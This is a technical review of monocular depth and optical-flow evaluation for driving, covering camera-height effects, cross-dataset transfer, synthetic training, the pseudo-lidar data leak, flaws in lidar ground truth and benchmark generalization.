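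Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, measured how a change in camera height affects a network that detects cars in 3D from one image. They trained and tested it in the CARLA driving simulator, so the look of the images stayed the same and only the height changed. Average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 76.5 to 41.0 when they raised the camera by 0.76 m, and to 41.7 when they lowered it by 0.70 m. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. With the higher camera, the network placed cars 0.63 m too near on average, and with the lower one 0.53 m too far, as the shortcut would lead it to do.

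At a stricter overlap of 70%, the score for the raised camera was 7.2. Supplying the true depth raised it to 39.0, while supplying the true dimensions of the cars made no difference. Depth was the largest source of error.

Kumar and colleagues also computed depth from the ground formula, using the new camera height, and found errors in the opposite direction. Averaging the two estimates inside the network improved results at unseen heights by more than 45%. Their proof that the ground formula must overestimate depth when the camera is higher is weak, because it drops a term that would cancel the error exactly. The overestimates they measured more likely come from misplaced contact points.

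### From KITTI to other driving datasets

Koledić and colleagues trained four earlier networks on KITTI and tested them on KITTI and DDAD without aligning the predictions to the true depths. They also tested MiDaS, which was trained on a mixture of datasets, but scaled and shifted its output to fit the true depths.

| Network | KITTI, AbsRel | DDAD, AbsRel | KITTI, $\delta_1$ | DDAD, $\delta_1$ |
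|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.090 | 0.378 | 91.4% | 20.1% |
| DIFFNet | 0.082 | 0.373 | 92.0% | 16.1% |
| NeWCRFs | 0.055 | 0.337 | 97.3% | 30.2% |
| iDisc | 0.053 | 0.274 | 97.1% | 38.4% |
| MiDaS (aligned) | 0.132 | 0.137 | 82.5% | 83.2% |

NeWCRFs predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 97% of pixels on KITTI but only 30% on DDAD. MiDaS had the highest error on KITTI and by far the lowest on DDAD. Its advantage on DDAD comes partly from its varied training data and partly from the alignment, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

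The next experiment explains much of the drop. It compared versions of one network, all trained on KITTI, that used the camera's properties differently. The plain version ignored them. One version corrected for focal length as Metric3D does. Another predicted the image row where each point would meet the ground if it dropped straight down, then converted that row to metres using the test camera's focal length, height and tilt. The last combined both corrections, giving more weight at each pixel to whichever seemed more certain. The figures are AbsRel without alignment.

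| Test dataset | Camera height | Plain | Focal length | Ground position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.66 m | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| DrivingStereo | 1.74 m | 0.256 | 0.120 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Waymo | 2.15 m | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Argoverse | 1.68 m | 0.463 | 0.105 | 0.147 | 0.105 |
| DDAD | 1.46 m | 0.161 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.118 |

The corrections made almost no difference on KITTI itself, so tests on KITTI alone would have given no reason to use them. They cut the error on Argoverse by more than three quarters. Argoverse's camera is almost as high as KITTI's, and correcting the focal length alone was enough. Waymo's camera is much higher, and the ground-position version did best there. Every version used the same training images, so unfamiliar streets and weather can't account for the part of the error that the corrections removed.

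The remaining error is about twice that on KITTI, and the corrections helped least on DDAD. Transfer to KITTI was nearly complete. Trained on DrivingStereo, the plain version had an AbsRel of 0.356 on KITTI and the combined version 0.070, not far above the 0.057 of the version trained on KITTI.

These results slightly overstate real-world accuracy because Koledić and colleagues estimated each camera's height and tilt from the dataset's laser depths, even for the test datasets. A carmaker would know roughly where it had mounted the camera, but the error grows when the height or tilt is wrong, and tilt changes as a car brakes or goes over a bump.

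Researchers have continued to train networks on single datasets. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) presents a network trained only on KITTI, without depth labels, that has an AbsRel of 0.158 on DDAD. Evaluators usually rescale the output of such networks to match the laser depths, because video from a single moving camera doesn't reveal absolute scale. This score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network would estimate distances in metres better than NeWCRFs.

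Many driving networks now train on several of these datasets at once. *SurroundNEXO* (2026) reports depth scores on nuScenes, Waymo, DDAD, KITTI and OpenScene, but uses only Argoverse, which it excluded from training, to test transfer.

### Networks trained only on rendered depth

Marigold, a depth network adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, learned depth only from rendered images. Later papers often reuse its training set. *Beyond Visual Ambiguity* (2026), for example, does so and reports 74,000 images from Hypersim, a set of rendered interiors, and 42,000 from Virtual KITTI 2.

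*ZipDepth* (Tosi, Bartolomei and colleagues, 2026) reports an AbsRel of 0.115 on KITTI for Marigold, which trained on rendered labels, and 0.110 for DPT-Large, which trained on a mixture that included real scenes. Liu and colleagues report 0.102 for Marigold. Both Marigold scores were computed after aligning its predictions to the true depths. Rendered labels were thus about as useful for KITTI as a large collection of real ones.

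Testing Marigold on KITTI favors synthetic training because Virtual KITTI 2 copies KITTI's streets and Stable Diffusion had already trained on a vast number of real pictures before it was trained on depth. On DDAD, which Virtual KITTI 2 doesn't imitate, Marigold's AbsRel is 0.178.

Its errors on rendered films are much larger, at 0.462 on *Sintel* and 0.921 on *Spring*. Almost every network in Liu and colleagues' comparison does far worse on these films than on KITTI, so rendered images can be hard for single-image depth. This is probably because a film scene can include both a nearby face and distant mountains, and fitting one scale and one shift to that whole range can leave very large relative errors on near objects.

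### From mixed datasets to a synthetic teacher

Before networks could train on many datasets together, researchers had to reconcile labels that mean different things. A laser gives metres. Software that reconstructs a scene from many photographs gives depth up to an unknown multiplier, and uncalibrated stereo pairs give disparity with an unknown scale and shift. MiDaS, first released in 2019, solved this by fitting each prediction to its label before scoring it during training:

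$$L = \min_{s,t}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s\,y_i + t - y_i^*|.$$

Here $y_i$ is the prediction at pixel $i$, $y_i^*$ is the label, and $s$ and $t$ are the best scale and shift for that image. If a network outputs 1, 2 and 3 where the labels are 12, 14 and 16, then $s = 2$ and $t = 10$ give a loss of zero. The network learns which surfaces are nearer and in what proportion, and the units of the labels don't matter. According to Liu and colleagues, this let the MiDaS series train on 1.1 million images from many sources. The drawback is that MiDaS gives only relative depth.

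Depth Anything, released in 2024, was trained on a larger scale, with 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones. Other depth networks supplied estimated labels ("pseudo-labels") for the unlabelled images. Its depth maps were robust but blurred around fine detail.

Depth Anything V2, from the same year, dropped the sensor labels. It first trained a large network, the teacher, on rendered images alone, starting from DINOv2, a general image network. The teacher then estimated depth for unlabelled real photographs, and those estimates were used to train a second network. This combined the exact labels of rendered images with the greater variety of real photographs.

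Litvynchuk, Livinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *EfficientDepth*, citing the Depth Anything V2 paper, that real depth data is generally sparse and sometimes noisy or inaccurate. Liu and colleagues add that sensors often fail on transparent and highly reflective surfaces, and that laser depths in driving datasets are noisy for distant or moving objects. A network trained on sensor labels learns the errors in those labels too. However, Litvynchuk and colleagues warn that a network trained only on rendered images may do poorly on real photographs.

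They trained their own network in a similar way, on 2 million labelled images and about 6 million pseudo-labelled ones. They took the pseudo-labels from the first Depth Anything because its large version gave the most geometrically consistent depth of the networks they tried. They then trained their network briefly on rendered images alone, which made object edges much sharper but worsened the standard scores by about 3%.

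Tosi and colleagues trained ZipDepth, a network small enough for a phone, entirely on depths estimated by Depth Anything V2. ZipDepth has an AbsRel of 0.123 on KITTI after alignment, compared with 0.077 for its teacher, which has 55 times as many parameters. The training pool held 14.1 million photographs, some of them from driving datasets other than KITTI. Training on only 1% of the pool raised the error on NYUv2, an indoor dataset, from 0.084 to 0.122, but barely changed the error on KITTI, which was 0.121. They conclude that a small sample covers driving scenes well. If so, more road photographs would not close the gap to the teacher, but a larger network might.

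### Single-image depth scores in 2026

Liu and colleagues evaluated the leading networks with one procedure and fitted a scale and shift to every prediction, including those of networks designed to output depth in metres. The figures below are AbsRel after that fit. Liu and colleagues exclude a network from the ranking on any dataset it trained on, so a few of the entries may not be zero-shot.

| Network | KITTI | DDAD |
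|---|---|---|
| MiDaS 3.1 | 0.122 | 0.182 |
| Marigold | 0.102 | 0.178 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.125 | 0.160 |
| Depth Anything V3 | 0.072 | 0.168 |
| Depth Pro | 0.068 | 0.216 |
| UniDepth | 0.040 | 0.102 |
| UniDepthV2 | 0.085 | 0.177 |
| MoGe | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| MoGe-2 | 0.048 | 0.104 |
| FoundationGeo | 0.049 | 0.094 |

Every network has a higher error on DDAD than on KITTI, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.2. Depth Pro is more accurate than Depth Anything V3 on KITTI but clearly less accurate on DDAD. Both datasets contain real road images from a car's front camera, and the alignment has already removed errors of overall scale. The choice of real dataset can therefore reverse a ranking, as can the move from rendered to real images.

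Other figures in the table should be read with caution. Liu and colleagues describe UniDepthV2 as an improvement on UniDepth, but in the table its error is about twice UniDepth's on both datasets. They use the same procedure for every network, which may put some at a disadvantage.

Changes in scoring alone can greatly change a network's result. Depth Anything V2 has an AbsRel on KITTI of 0.125 in the table, 0.095 when Liu and colleagues fit the scale and shift to inverse depth instead, and 0.077 in Tosi and colleagues' test. Litvynchuk and colleagues, who tested on only 161 KITTI images, list it at 0.012. Image size also matters. Koledić and colleagues found that UniDepth's error on KITTI, without alignment, rose from 0.056 at its training image size to 0.136 on images 640 pixels wide.

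The newest networks again address metric scale and use real data. MoGe-2 (2025) predicts the scene's shape and a single scale factor separately. It trains on real depth labels, using a network trained on rendered labels to filter out their errors. FoundationGeo reports that metric errors also vary across the image, so one scale factor per image can't correct them all. It identifies a mismatch between training and test focal lengths as a main obstacle, and adds training images rendered at many focal lengths.

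Benchmarks may also share too much with the training data. *Depth2Pose* (2026) scores depth networks by how much they help estimate the camera's movement between two photographs, which requires no depth labels. Networks with low depth errors on existing benchmarks also scored well this way on those benchmarks, but not necessarily on 24 new scenes of statues and vegetation, none of which is a driving scene.

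### The pseudo-lidar leak

Around 2019, methods called pseudo-lidar used single-image depth to detect cars in 3D. They run a depth network on an image, turn each pixel into a 3D point, and pass the points to a detector designed for laser scans. They scored very well on KITTI's validation images, which made single-image depth seem good enough for this task, but they scored much less well on its hidden test images.

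Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, traced the difference to overlapping data. KITTI publishes 7,481 labelled images for 3D detection, which researchers commonly divide into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Depth researchers divide KITTI's recordings differently, and their usual training set included 1,226 (32.5%) of the detection validation images. The depth networks had therefore already trained on the correct depths for about a third of the images used to test the detectors.

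The accuracy of car detection from a single image depends mostly on how well the method estimates distance. When Simonelli and colleagues replaced each car's estimated distance with the true one, the average precision of PatchNet, a leading pseudo-lidar method, rose from 16.2 to 41.9. Correcting the cars' dimensions instead raised it only to 19.0.

To measure the leak, they built a new depth training set of about the same size, leaving out every recording used for detection and every image taken within 200 m of a detection image. They trained BTS, a leading depth network at the time, on each set and fed its output to two pseudo-lidar detectors. The scores are average precision for cars of moderate difficulty.

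| Detector | Depth training set | Validation | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Lidar | Usual, overlapping | 13.40 | 6.40 |
| PatchNet | Usual, overlapping | 18.22 | 8.70 |
| Pseudo-Lidar | Separated | 9.35 | 6.86 |
| PatchNet | Separated | 10.55 | 7.42 |

With the overlapping set, both detectors scored more than twice as high on validation as on the hidden test. Removing the overlap cut PatchNet's validation score by 42% and its test score by 15%. It also raised BTS's AbsRel on the validation images from 0.072 to 0.105, so the leak had made the depth estimates look too accurate as well.

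Simonelli and colleagues were surprised that a gap between validation and test scores remained after the separation. On easy cars, PatchNet scored 20.8 on validation and 10.9 on the test, whereas methods that work directly from the image typically lose 3 to 5 points. They suggest that the gap remains because streets in the same city look alike even when they are more than 200 m apart. Their evidence for this bias is weaker on cars of moderate difficulty, where the remaining gaps of 2.5 and 3.1 points are no larger than those of the image-only methods.

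The original Pseudo-Lidar paper briefly mentioned the possible bias, but later papers kept the same training procedure. On the hidden test images, published pseudo-lidar methods did not outperform the best methods that worked directly from the image.

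## What lidar ground truth leaves out, from 2012

The KITTI scores in the previous sections measure error against ground truth that comes mostly from a laser scanner. Some of that ground truth is wrong, which can penalize accurate methods and makes the gap between rendered and real images look wider than it is. Many pixels have no ground truth, so errors there aren't counted, which makes the gap look narrower.

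### Where the laser returns nothing

A laser scanner can measure a surface only if enough of its light comes back. *Mind the Gap* (Schilling, Gutsche and colleagues, 2020) collects published measurements for the scanner model on the KITTI car. The scanner's range is about 50 m for surfaces that reflect 10% of the light and 120 m for those that reflect 80%. Readings from the road surface start to disappear at about 50 m, while cars and foliage still return some light up to 120 m.

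Shiny surfaces such as car paint, windows and puddles can reflect the beam away from the scanner, which leaves gaps at any distance. Small objects can also fall between the beams, which are 0.42 degrees apart vertically in a typical automotive scanner. At 50 m the beams are 37 cm apart, so a box 30 cm high lying on the road may get no reading.

The scanner also covers a smaller vertical angle than the camera, so the upper part of the image has almost no ground truth to correct a network trained on lidar alone. *Semi-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency Using Deep Neural Network* (Amiri, Loo and Zhang, 2019) compares its network, SemiDepth, with DORN, which was trained only on lidar. DORN had the lower root-mean-square error on KITTI, a score that gives extra weight to large errors, at 2.89 m against SemiDepth's 3.46 m. But DORN's depth maps were visibly wrong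 in the top part of the image, where KITTI has no ground truth to score them. SemiDepth was also trained on stereo pairs, which cover the whole image.

### Where the laser returns the wrong depth

The scanner and the camera sit in different places, so the laser can reach surfaces that are hidden from the camera. Suppose the scanner is 30 cm to one side of a camera with KITTI's focal length, and a post stands 5 m away in front of a wall at 20 m. The laser hits some parts of the wall that the post hides from the camera. When software projects these points into the image, they fall on the post, up to 31 pixels from its edge. A post 10 cm wide covers only 14 pixels, so wall readings can land anywhere on it. A method that correctly puts the post at 5 m has a relative error of 0.75 at those points.

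Moving objects cause another kind of error. The KITTI scanner takes about 25 milliseconds to sweep across the camera's 90-degree view. A car crossing at 36 km/h moves 25 cm in that time, which is about 9 pixels at a distance of 20 m. KITTI's positioning system corrects for the motion of the recording car but not for that of other moving objects. Merging 11 scans therefore spreads the crossing car's points over about 10 m.

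Uhrig and colleagues measured these errors by comparing several kinds of depth map with the hand-cleaned KITTI 2015 ground truth. The figures are average disparity errors in pixels.

| Depth map | On cars | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Single laser scan | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 11 merged scans | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| Merged scans after automatic cleaning | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Classical stereo, used for the cleaning | 1.2 | 1.1 |

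A single laser scan was very accurate on static surroundings, but on cars its error was three times that of an ordinary stereo method. The comparison on cars somewhat favors stereo, because KITTI's makers used the same kind of stereo method when they fitted the 2015 car models.

The automatic cleaning may introduce a bias too. Checking the laser against stereo removes most errors on shiny and transparent surfaces, but it can also remove correct laser readings where stereo is wrong. The remaining pixels are therefore ones where classical stereo does well, so the cleaned maps test a network less on places where matching is hard.

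### Raw and cleaned answers give different scores

For years, researchers scored single-image depth networks on KITTI against raw individual lidar scans. Cleaned maps now exist for 652 of the 697 usual test images. *Disentangling Object Motion and Occlusion for Unsupervised Multi-frame Monocular Depth* (2022) still used the raw scans for its main results because they were the most common choice, and reported scores against the cleaned maps separately.

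Amiri and colleagues scored the raw scans against the cleaned maps, as if the scans were a method's output. AbsRel was only 0.010, but the root-mean-square error was 1.21 m, about 40% of DORN's. A few large errors, such as a wall's depth recorded on a post in front of it, would produce this pattern. The comparison probably understates the raw scans' error, since it covers only the 55% of laser points where the cleaned map also has a value, and the cleaning had removed many of the doubtful points.

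Networks' scores depend noticeably on the ground truth used. A network by Kuznietsov and colleagues has an AbsRel of 0.113 against raw scans in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018), which introduced Monodepth2, and 0.089 against cleaned maps in Amiri and colleagues' table. SVSM's error falls from 0.094 to 0.077. About a fifth of these two networks' apparent error may thus come from the raw scans. But DORN's error rises from 0.072 to 0.080, so the two sets of results probably differ in more than the ground truth. DORN is ahead of SVSM only against the raw scans.

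Errors in the ground truth also make training worse. SemiDepth's AbsRel on the 200 KITTI 2015 images fell from 0.120 to 0.108 when Amiri and colleagues replaced the raw lidar scans in its training data with cleaned depth maps.

### A calibration that used the leading methods

To turn laser points into ground truth for an image, researchers need to know the scanner's exact position and orientation relative to the camera. For the 2012 benchmark, Geiger and colleagues estimated these automatically, then refined the estimate. The refinement jointly minimised the mismatch at a few edges that a person had marked in both the laser points and the photographs, and the number of pixels where the benchmark's top stereo methods disagreed with the laser.

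This is partly circular, since the methods under test helped to set the ground truth. The possible bias is limited because the position has only six adjustable numbers, three for rotation and three for location, and the same values must fit many images. The calibration therefore cannot hide a method's mistakes on a particular wall or car. But it can absorb an error that the leading methods share everywhere, such as a small constant offset, and so favour methods that make the same error.

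Calibration errors matter most at the edges of objects. At KITTI's focal length, a rotation error of 0.1 degrees moves every laser point by about 1.2 pixels. On a flat road, where disparity changes by a third of a pixel per row, this shifts the ground-truth disparity by at most 0.4 pixels. At the edge of a car, the same error can assign the background's depth to the car. Geiger and colleagues did not report how much using the leading methods in the calibration changed the ranking.

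The 3-pixel threshold keeps most calibration errors from affecting the score, but it makes the score imprecise at long range. For an object 50 m away, any estimate between 36 m and 82 m counts as correct, although a laser measures that distance far more precisely.

### Cars made from computer models

For moving vehicles in the 2015 edition, the laser provides only part of the ground truth, because the KITTI team fitted computer models of cars and gave hand-marked points the most influence on the fit. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency* (2016), the paper that introduced MonoDepth, judged the result much better than projected laser points, but noted that the models don't line up perfectly with the outlines of the real cars and give ambiguous values on windows.

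A car window has two reasonable depths, that of the glass and that of the seat behind it. If the glass is 10 m away and the seat is 1 m behind it, their disparities are 37.8 and 34.4 pixels. The 3.4-pixel difference exceeds both of KITTI's error thresholds, 3 pixels and 5%, so a network that matches the seat is counted as wrong if the ground-truth car model has solid glass. At 20 m the two disparities differ by less than a pixel, and both answers pass. The problem therefore mainly affects nearby cars, which cover the most pixels.

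The best fine-tuned flow networks still get about 5% of vehicle pixels wrong, against about 3% of background pixels. Some of that difference may come from errors in the fitted vehicle models, but a leaderboard score doesn't separate those from the network's own errors. Fine-tuning on the public scenes can also teach a network to reproduce the vehicle models' errors, and the hidden scenes may not reveal this because their ground truth was made the same way.

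### Shadows and reflections

Even with perfect laser measurements, KITTI's ground truth would disagree with the visible motion of some shadows. If two cars drive at 36 km/h, one 15 m behind the other, the front car's shadow stays at the same place in the rear car's camera image, so its image motion is zero. The road under the shadow comes 1 m nearer in each tenth of a second, which moves it about 5.5 pixels down the image. KITTI uses the road's motion as the ground truth for those pixels, so it counts a network that tracks the shadow as wrong, with an error of about 5.5 pixels.

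Wälchli and Favaro found that RAFT moves a car's shadow along with the car, while KITTI's ground truth gives the shadow the motion of the road beneath it. This happened both after training on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D and after training on their own pasted images. They argue that RAFT's output is correct under the strict definition of optical flow, which follows brightness, and call the disagreement a major problem for evaluation because better methods can't reduce it. That goes too far, because a network could learn to report the motion of surfaces, which is what KITTI scores and is more useful to a driver. However, a fifth of the pasted objects in their training set were semi-transparent shadows labelled with the background's motion, and the trained network still moved real shadows with their cars.

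They did not measure how many pixels this affects. The disagreement also occurs in synthetic data when a renderer calculates motion from surfaces, because it gives a shadow the motion of the ground, just as KITTI does.

Reflections have a similar effect on depth. If a puddle 10 m ahead reflects a building and the light has travelled 40 m in all, a stereo method that matches the reflection will put the puddle at 40 m, turning a flat piece of road into a deep hole. The laser beam usually bounces off the water away from the sensor, so the benchmark has no ground truth there and doesn't score the mistake.

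### A test with an answer at almost every pixel

Schilling and colleagues built a benchmark to measure errors in these gaps. They mounted 17 cameras on a cargo bike and recorded nine hours of street scenes in Heidelberg, Germany, over five weeks. The cameras took pictures at the same moment, so nothing moved between views. The company rabbitAI computed the depth of each pixel from the differences between the views, and people checked and corrected the results. Where a pixel showed both a transparent surface and something behind it, the ground truth was the depth of the transparent surface.

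The test used 100 scenes, with images processed to have the same resolution and coloured fringes as KITTI's, and similar blur. It compared four published single-image depth networks, all trained on KITTI. Before scoring, a scale and an offset were fitted to each prediction using only the pixels on the street.

Average errors are a poor guide to whether a car would brake, so they counted specific kinds of failure. A missed obstacle is a point in the true depth map, between 0.3 and 2 m above the street and no more than 5 m from it, with no matching obstacle within 25 pixels in the network's output. An invented obstacle is an obstacle point in the output with no match in the true depths. They also counted both kinds on the street itself, to catch objects such as a barrier across the road. Finally, they counted false bumps and dips, where the unevenness of a patch of road differs from the truth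 by more than 7 cm.

For each kind, the failure rate is the share of scenes with at least one such point within a chosen distance:

$$E(\delta) = \frac{\text{scenes with a failure nearer than } \delta}{\text{all scenes}}.$$

The table gives the rates at 30 m, and the AbsRel over all pixels with ground truth for comparison.

| Network | Missed, near or on street | Invented, near or on street | Missed, on street | Invented, on street | False bumps | Mean | AbsRel |
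|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDepth | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.267 |
| DenseDepth | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.250 |
| MonoResMatch | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.293 |
| BTS | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.274 |

BTS, one of the best networks on KITTI, came last. Its depth maps showed a nonexistent obstacle within 30 m in all 100 scenes, and over the street itself in 92 of them, where a car relying on BTS could have braked for nothing. Yet its AbsRel was nearly the same as SemiDepth's, at 0.274 against 0.267.

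BTS also had the lowest rates of missed obstacles near the street and of false bumps. If the mean left out the two scores for invented obstacles, BTS would come first, with 0.22 against SemiDepth's 0.25. The reversal therefore comes entirely from invented obstacles, the kind of error that lidar is least able to expose. A laser gets no return from empty sky, so KITTI has no depth values there and can't penalize a network for predicting a solid object.

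Schilling and colleagues blame the training data. BTS was trained on lidar, and its output was convincing in the lower half of the image, where it had plenty of labels, but very wrong in the upper half. Amiri and colleagues had seen the same pattern in DORN. Lidar training doesn't explain every error, though, because MonoResMatch was trained on stereo and still predicted obstacles that weren't there in 82 scenes.

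### Objections to the Heidelberg test

Three of the six people who wrote the paper worked for rabbitAI, which sells the kind of depth data that the paper recommends over lidar, so its comparison of the two deserves some caution. The paper puts the distance beyond which lidar is more accurate at 37.8 m, assuming a camera error taken from tests on synthetic scenes. It also gives the camera rig's error at 300 m as 15 m. Such errors grow with the square of the distance, so that figure would put the crossover at about 28 m for the laser error of 0.13 m that the paper cites.

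This doesn't undermine the main finding, because knowing that there is no object in the sky above a street doesn't require a precise depth map. The rates of missed obstacles depend more on the quality of rabbitAI's data. Cameras also have trouble with blank and shiny surfaces, and the paper has no independent measurement of the same streets to check the data against.

The cargo bike is a more serious complication. It let the team approach awkward scenes that a car in traffic could not, but its cameras were positioned differently from KITTI's. Networks trained on KITTI judge distance largely from how high an object appears in the image, so a new camera position alone can cause errors. The street fit suggests that this happened. On average, it moved road points that BTS had put at 10 m to about 12 m, and those that DenseDepth had put at 10 m to about 16 m. This correction puts the road in roughly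 the right place but may be wrong for a tree or a sign above it. The test can't show how many of the failures come from lidar's gaps and how many from the unfamiliar camera.

The sample is also small, at 100 scenes. A failure rate near 0.3 then has a standard error of about 0.05, so the differences in missed obstacles between BTS, MonoResMatch and SemiDepth could be due to chance. The difference in invented obstacles between BTS and SemiDepth is far too large to be explained that way. A single wrong point fails a scene, which suits a safety test but makes the rates sensitive to stray pixels.

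All four networks date from before training on rendered depth became common. Rendered images have depth labels for tree branches and the upper walls of buildings, so training on them might fix the fault seen in BTS. The Heidelberg results can't confirm this, but they give a reason to expect rendered labels to help in places where KITTI can't measure the improvement.

### Answers with error bars

Another remedy is to keep the laser and publish an uncertainty estimate for each ground-truth value. Kondermann, Nair and colleagues (2016) did this in *The HCI Benchmark Suite* for the driving dataset now known as HD1K. They scanned an empty 300 m stretch of street with a surveying scanner that left only 1 to 2 cm between points. They then drove along it with stereo cameras and worked out the cameras' position in each frame by matching marked features in the scan to the images.

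The camera positions, camera calibration and laser points are all uncertain. Kondermann and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling, drawing many random values from these uncertainties and recomputing the ground truth each time. Each pixel's error bar is the interquartile range of its results, the width of the middle half of the values. If that range is 3 pixels at one location and 0.2 at another, a network's error of 1 pixel is much more meaningful at the second. Users can ignore pixels whose uncertainty exceeds a limit they choose.

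The method requires control over the street, so the team filmed in only one location. To vary the content, they hired about 40 actors, recorded in three seasons and had firefighters flood the road to make puddles. The scan shows an empty street, so there are only rough estimates for moving people and vehicles, which make up about 6% of the pixels and are the objects a driver most needs to notice. According to the Heidelberg Collaboratory for Image Processing's *HD1K Benchmark Suite*, the public training set has 1,000 frames with error bars for flow and masks for moving objects.

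HD1K's images are about twice as wide as KITTI's, and its ground truth still has an uncertainty of around 3 pixels in some regions. Kondermann and colleagues estimate that KITTI's 3-pixel accuracy would correspond to about 6 pixels at HD1K's image size. They wanted ground truth ten times as accurate as the best method, but neither dataset meets that standard throughout.

### Judging depth without a depth sensor

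*Depth2Pose*, the 2026 test based on camera movement, needs no depth measurements. For each pair of photographs, it finds up to 2,048 matching points and passes them, with a network's predicted depth at each, to a solver that estimates how the camera moved. More accurate depths should bring this estimate closer to the true movement, which comes from software that reconstructs a scene from many pictures. A pair adds to the score, which runs from 0 to 100, if its estimated rotation and direction of travel are within 10 degrees of the truth.

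MoGe-2 scored 82.7 on four standard datasets, and one version of Depth Anything V3 scored 70.3. On 12 new scenes of trees and shrubs, where lidar works badly, Depth Anything V3 scored higher, with 75.0 to MoGe-2's 72.9.

These rankings are weaker evidence than they look. A solver that used only the matching points scored 84.0 on the standard datasets, higher than the score with any network's depths, so the test partly measures how much each network's depths lower the score. Some of the totals also look wrong, because several networks score lower over all 24 new scenes than on either half, which is impossible for an average of the two.

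The approach can't check distances in metres, because two photographs don't determine the overall scale. It tests depth only where points match, so mirrors and other shiny surfaces go unscored, much as they do with lidar. A moving car would mostly go unscored too, since its points don't fit the single camera movement that the solver estimates.

### Which failures a lidar-scored test can reveal

Errors in the ground truth explain little of why flow networks do worse on KITTI. Even a single uncleaned laser scan is wrong on only 1.6% of its pixels by KITTI's rule, whereas networks trained on rendered images are typically wrong on 10% to 17%. Training on Virtual KITTI 2, whose ground truth doesn't come from lidar, gives most of the benefit of fine-tuning on KITTI, so learning the peculiarities of KITTI's lidar and car models can account for at most about a quarter of that benefit.

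The best fine-tuned stereo networks are wrong on about 1.4% of pixels, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points may come from how well a network has learned patterns specific to the lidar ground truth.

How well lidar ground truth catches a given kind of failure depends on whether the laser has a reading at the right place and how strictly the score uses that reading.

| Failure | What a KITTI score registers |
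|---|---|
| Wrong distance to the road, walls or parked cars nearby | Most large errors |
| Every distance wrong by the same factor | The full error, unless evaluators first align the prediction to the laser |
| Wrong distance to an object 50 m away | Only errors above 3 pixels in stereo tests; smaller ones also count in AbsRel if the laser has a reading |
| Wrong depth or motion on a moving car | Large errors, with doubtful answers at windows and outlines |
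| Wrong motion of a pedestrian or cyclist | Nothing in the 2015 flow test, which masks them out |
| Puddles and shop windows at the wrong depth | Usually nothing |
| An invented object in the sky | Nothing |

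## Does a better score predict better results elsewhere? From 2018

Nobody has ground truth for most of the roads a car will drive on, so anyone choosing a flow network for them has to assume that the one with the better score on other images will also do better on the road. Since 2018, researchers have tested this assumption. It holds well when the networks differ greatly in accuracy but is unreliable when all of them are good.

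### One network for several benchmarks

Before 2018, teams often fine-tuned one version of a network for Sintel and another for KITTI, then listed both under the same name, each only on the leaderboard it was tuned for. The Robust Vision Challenge, first held at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018, required entrants in its flow competition to run one method with the same settings on Sintel, KITTI 2015, HD1K and Middlebury. Heidelberg University helped to organise the challenge with Andreas Geiger, one of KITTI's creators, and teams from Tübingen, Zurich and Munich.

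The winner was a version of PWC-Net that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on Sintel, KITTI and HD1K together, using two image pairs from each in every training step. Its error on KITTI's hidden scenes was 11.63%, compared with 9.60% for the version they had tuned for KITTI alone. On Sintel final, it did slightly better than the version tuned for Sintel, with an EPE of 4.90 against 5.04. They explain that varied training data reduces overfitting on Sintel because its test scenes differ more from its training scenes than KITTI's do, as KITTI's hidden scenes closely resemble its public ones.

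The challenge could not show how a network performs on unfamiliar images, because its rules let entrants train on the public part of each benchmark. *ROB18 submission*, about an entry from the University of Freiburg, reports fine-tuning on a mixture of KITTI, Middlebury and ETH3D, three of the challenge's benchmarks. A good result on every benchmark therefore showed that one network could learn several kinds of images at once.

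Middlebury comes closest to a test on new images, because it was the only benchmark that Sun and colleagues left out of the training. They judged its eight training pairs too few and too small. The winning network of 2018 had an EPE of 0.33 on Middlebury's test images, no better than the 0.32 of Classic+NL, a much older hand-designed method that had come fourth on KITTI in 2012.

The challenge also ranked entries by their places in the separate tables. A place doesn't show how far a network scored behind the leader, and it can change when other teams enter or withdraw.

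### Twenty networks on six unfamiliar datasets

Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss (2025), in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, removed the training overlap. They tested the C+T checkpoints of 20 networks, which were variants of 13 designs. They measured in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data that looks like the training data, using FlyingThings3D pairs held back from training. Then they measured accuracy on six datasets that none of the checkpoints had trained on: the films Sintel and Spring, the real driving sets KITTI and HD1K, and the rendered driving sets Driving and VIPER.

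Their score is WAUC, short for weighted area under the curve, which combines 100 error thresholds:

$$\text{WAUC} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k R_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k}, \qquad w_k = 1 - \frac{k-1}{100}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the share of pixels with an error of at most $k/20$ pixels. The thresholds run from 0.05 to 5 pixels, and stricter thresholds get more weight. A method off by half a pixel everywhere scores 83%, and one off by two and a half pixels everywhere scores 26%, although both have a perfect Fl-all. Errors of 6 and 60 pixels both add nothing to the score.

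Accuracy on FlyingThings3D, which consists of rendered images of random flying objects, predicted accuracy on real road images well. Across the 20 networks, the correlation was 0.977 for KITTI and 0.931 for HD1K, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line. It was lower for Spring, at 0.667.

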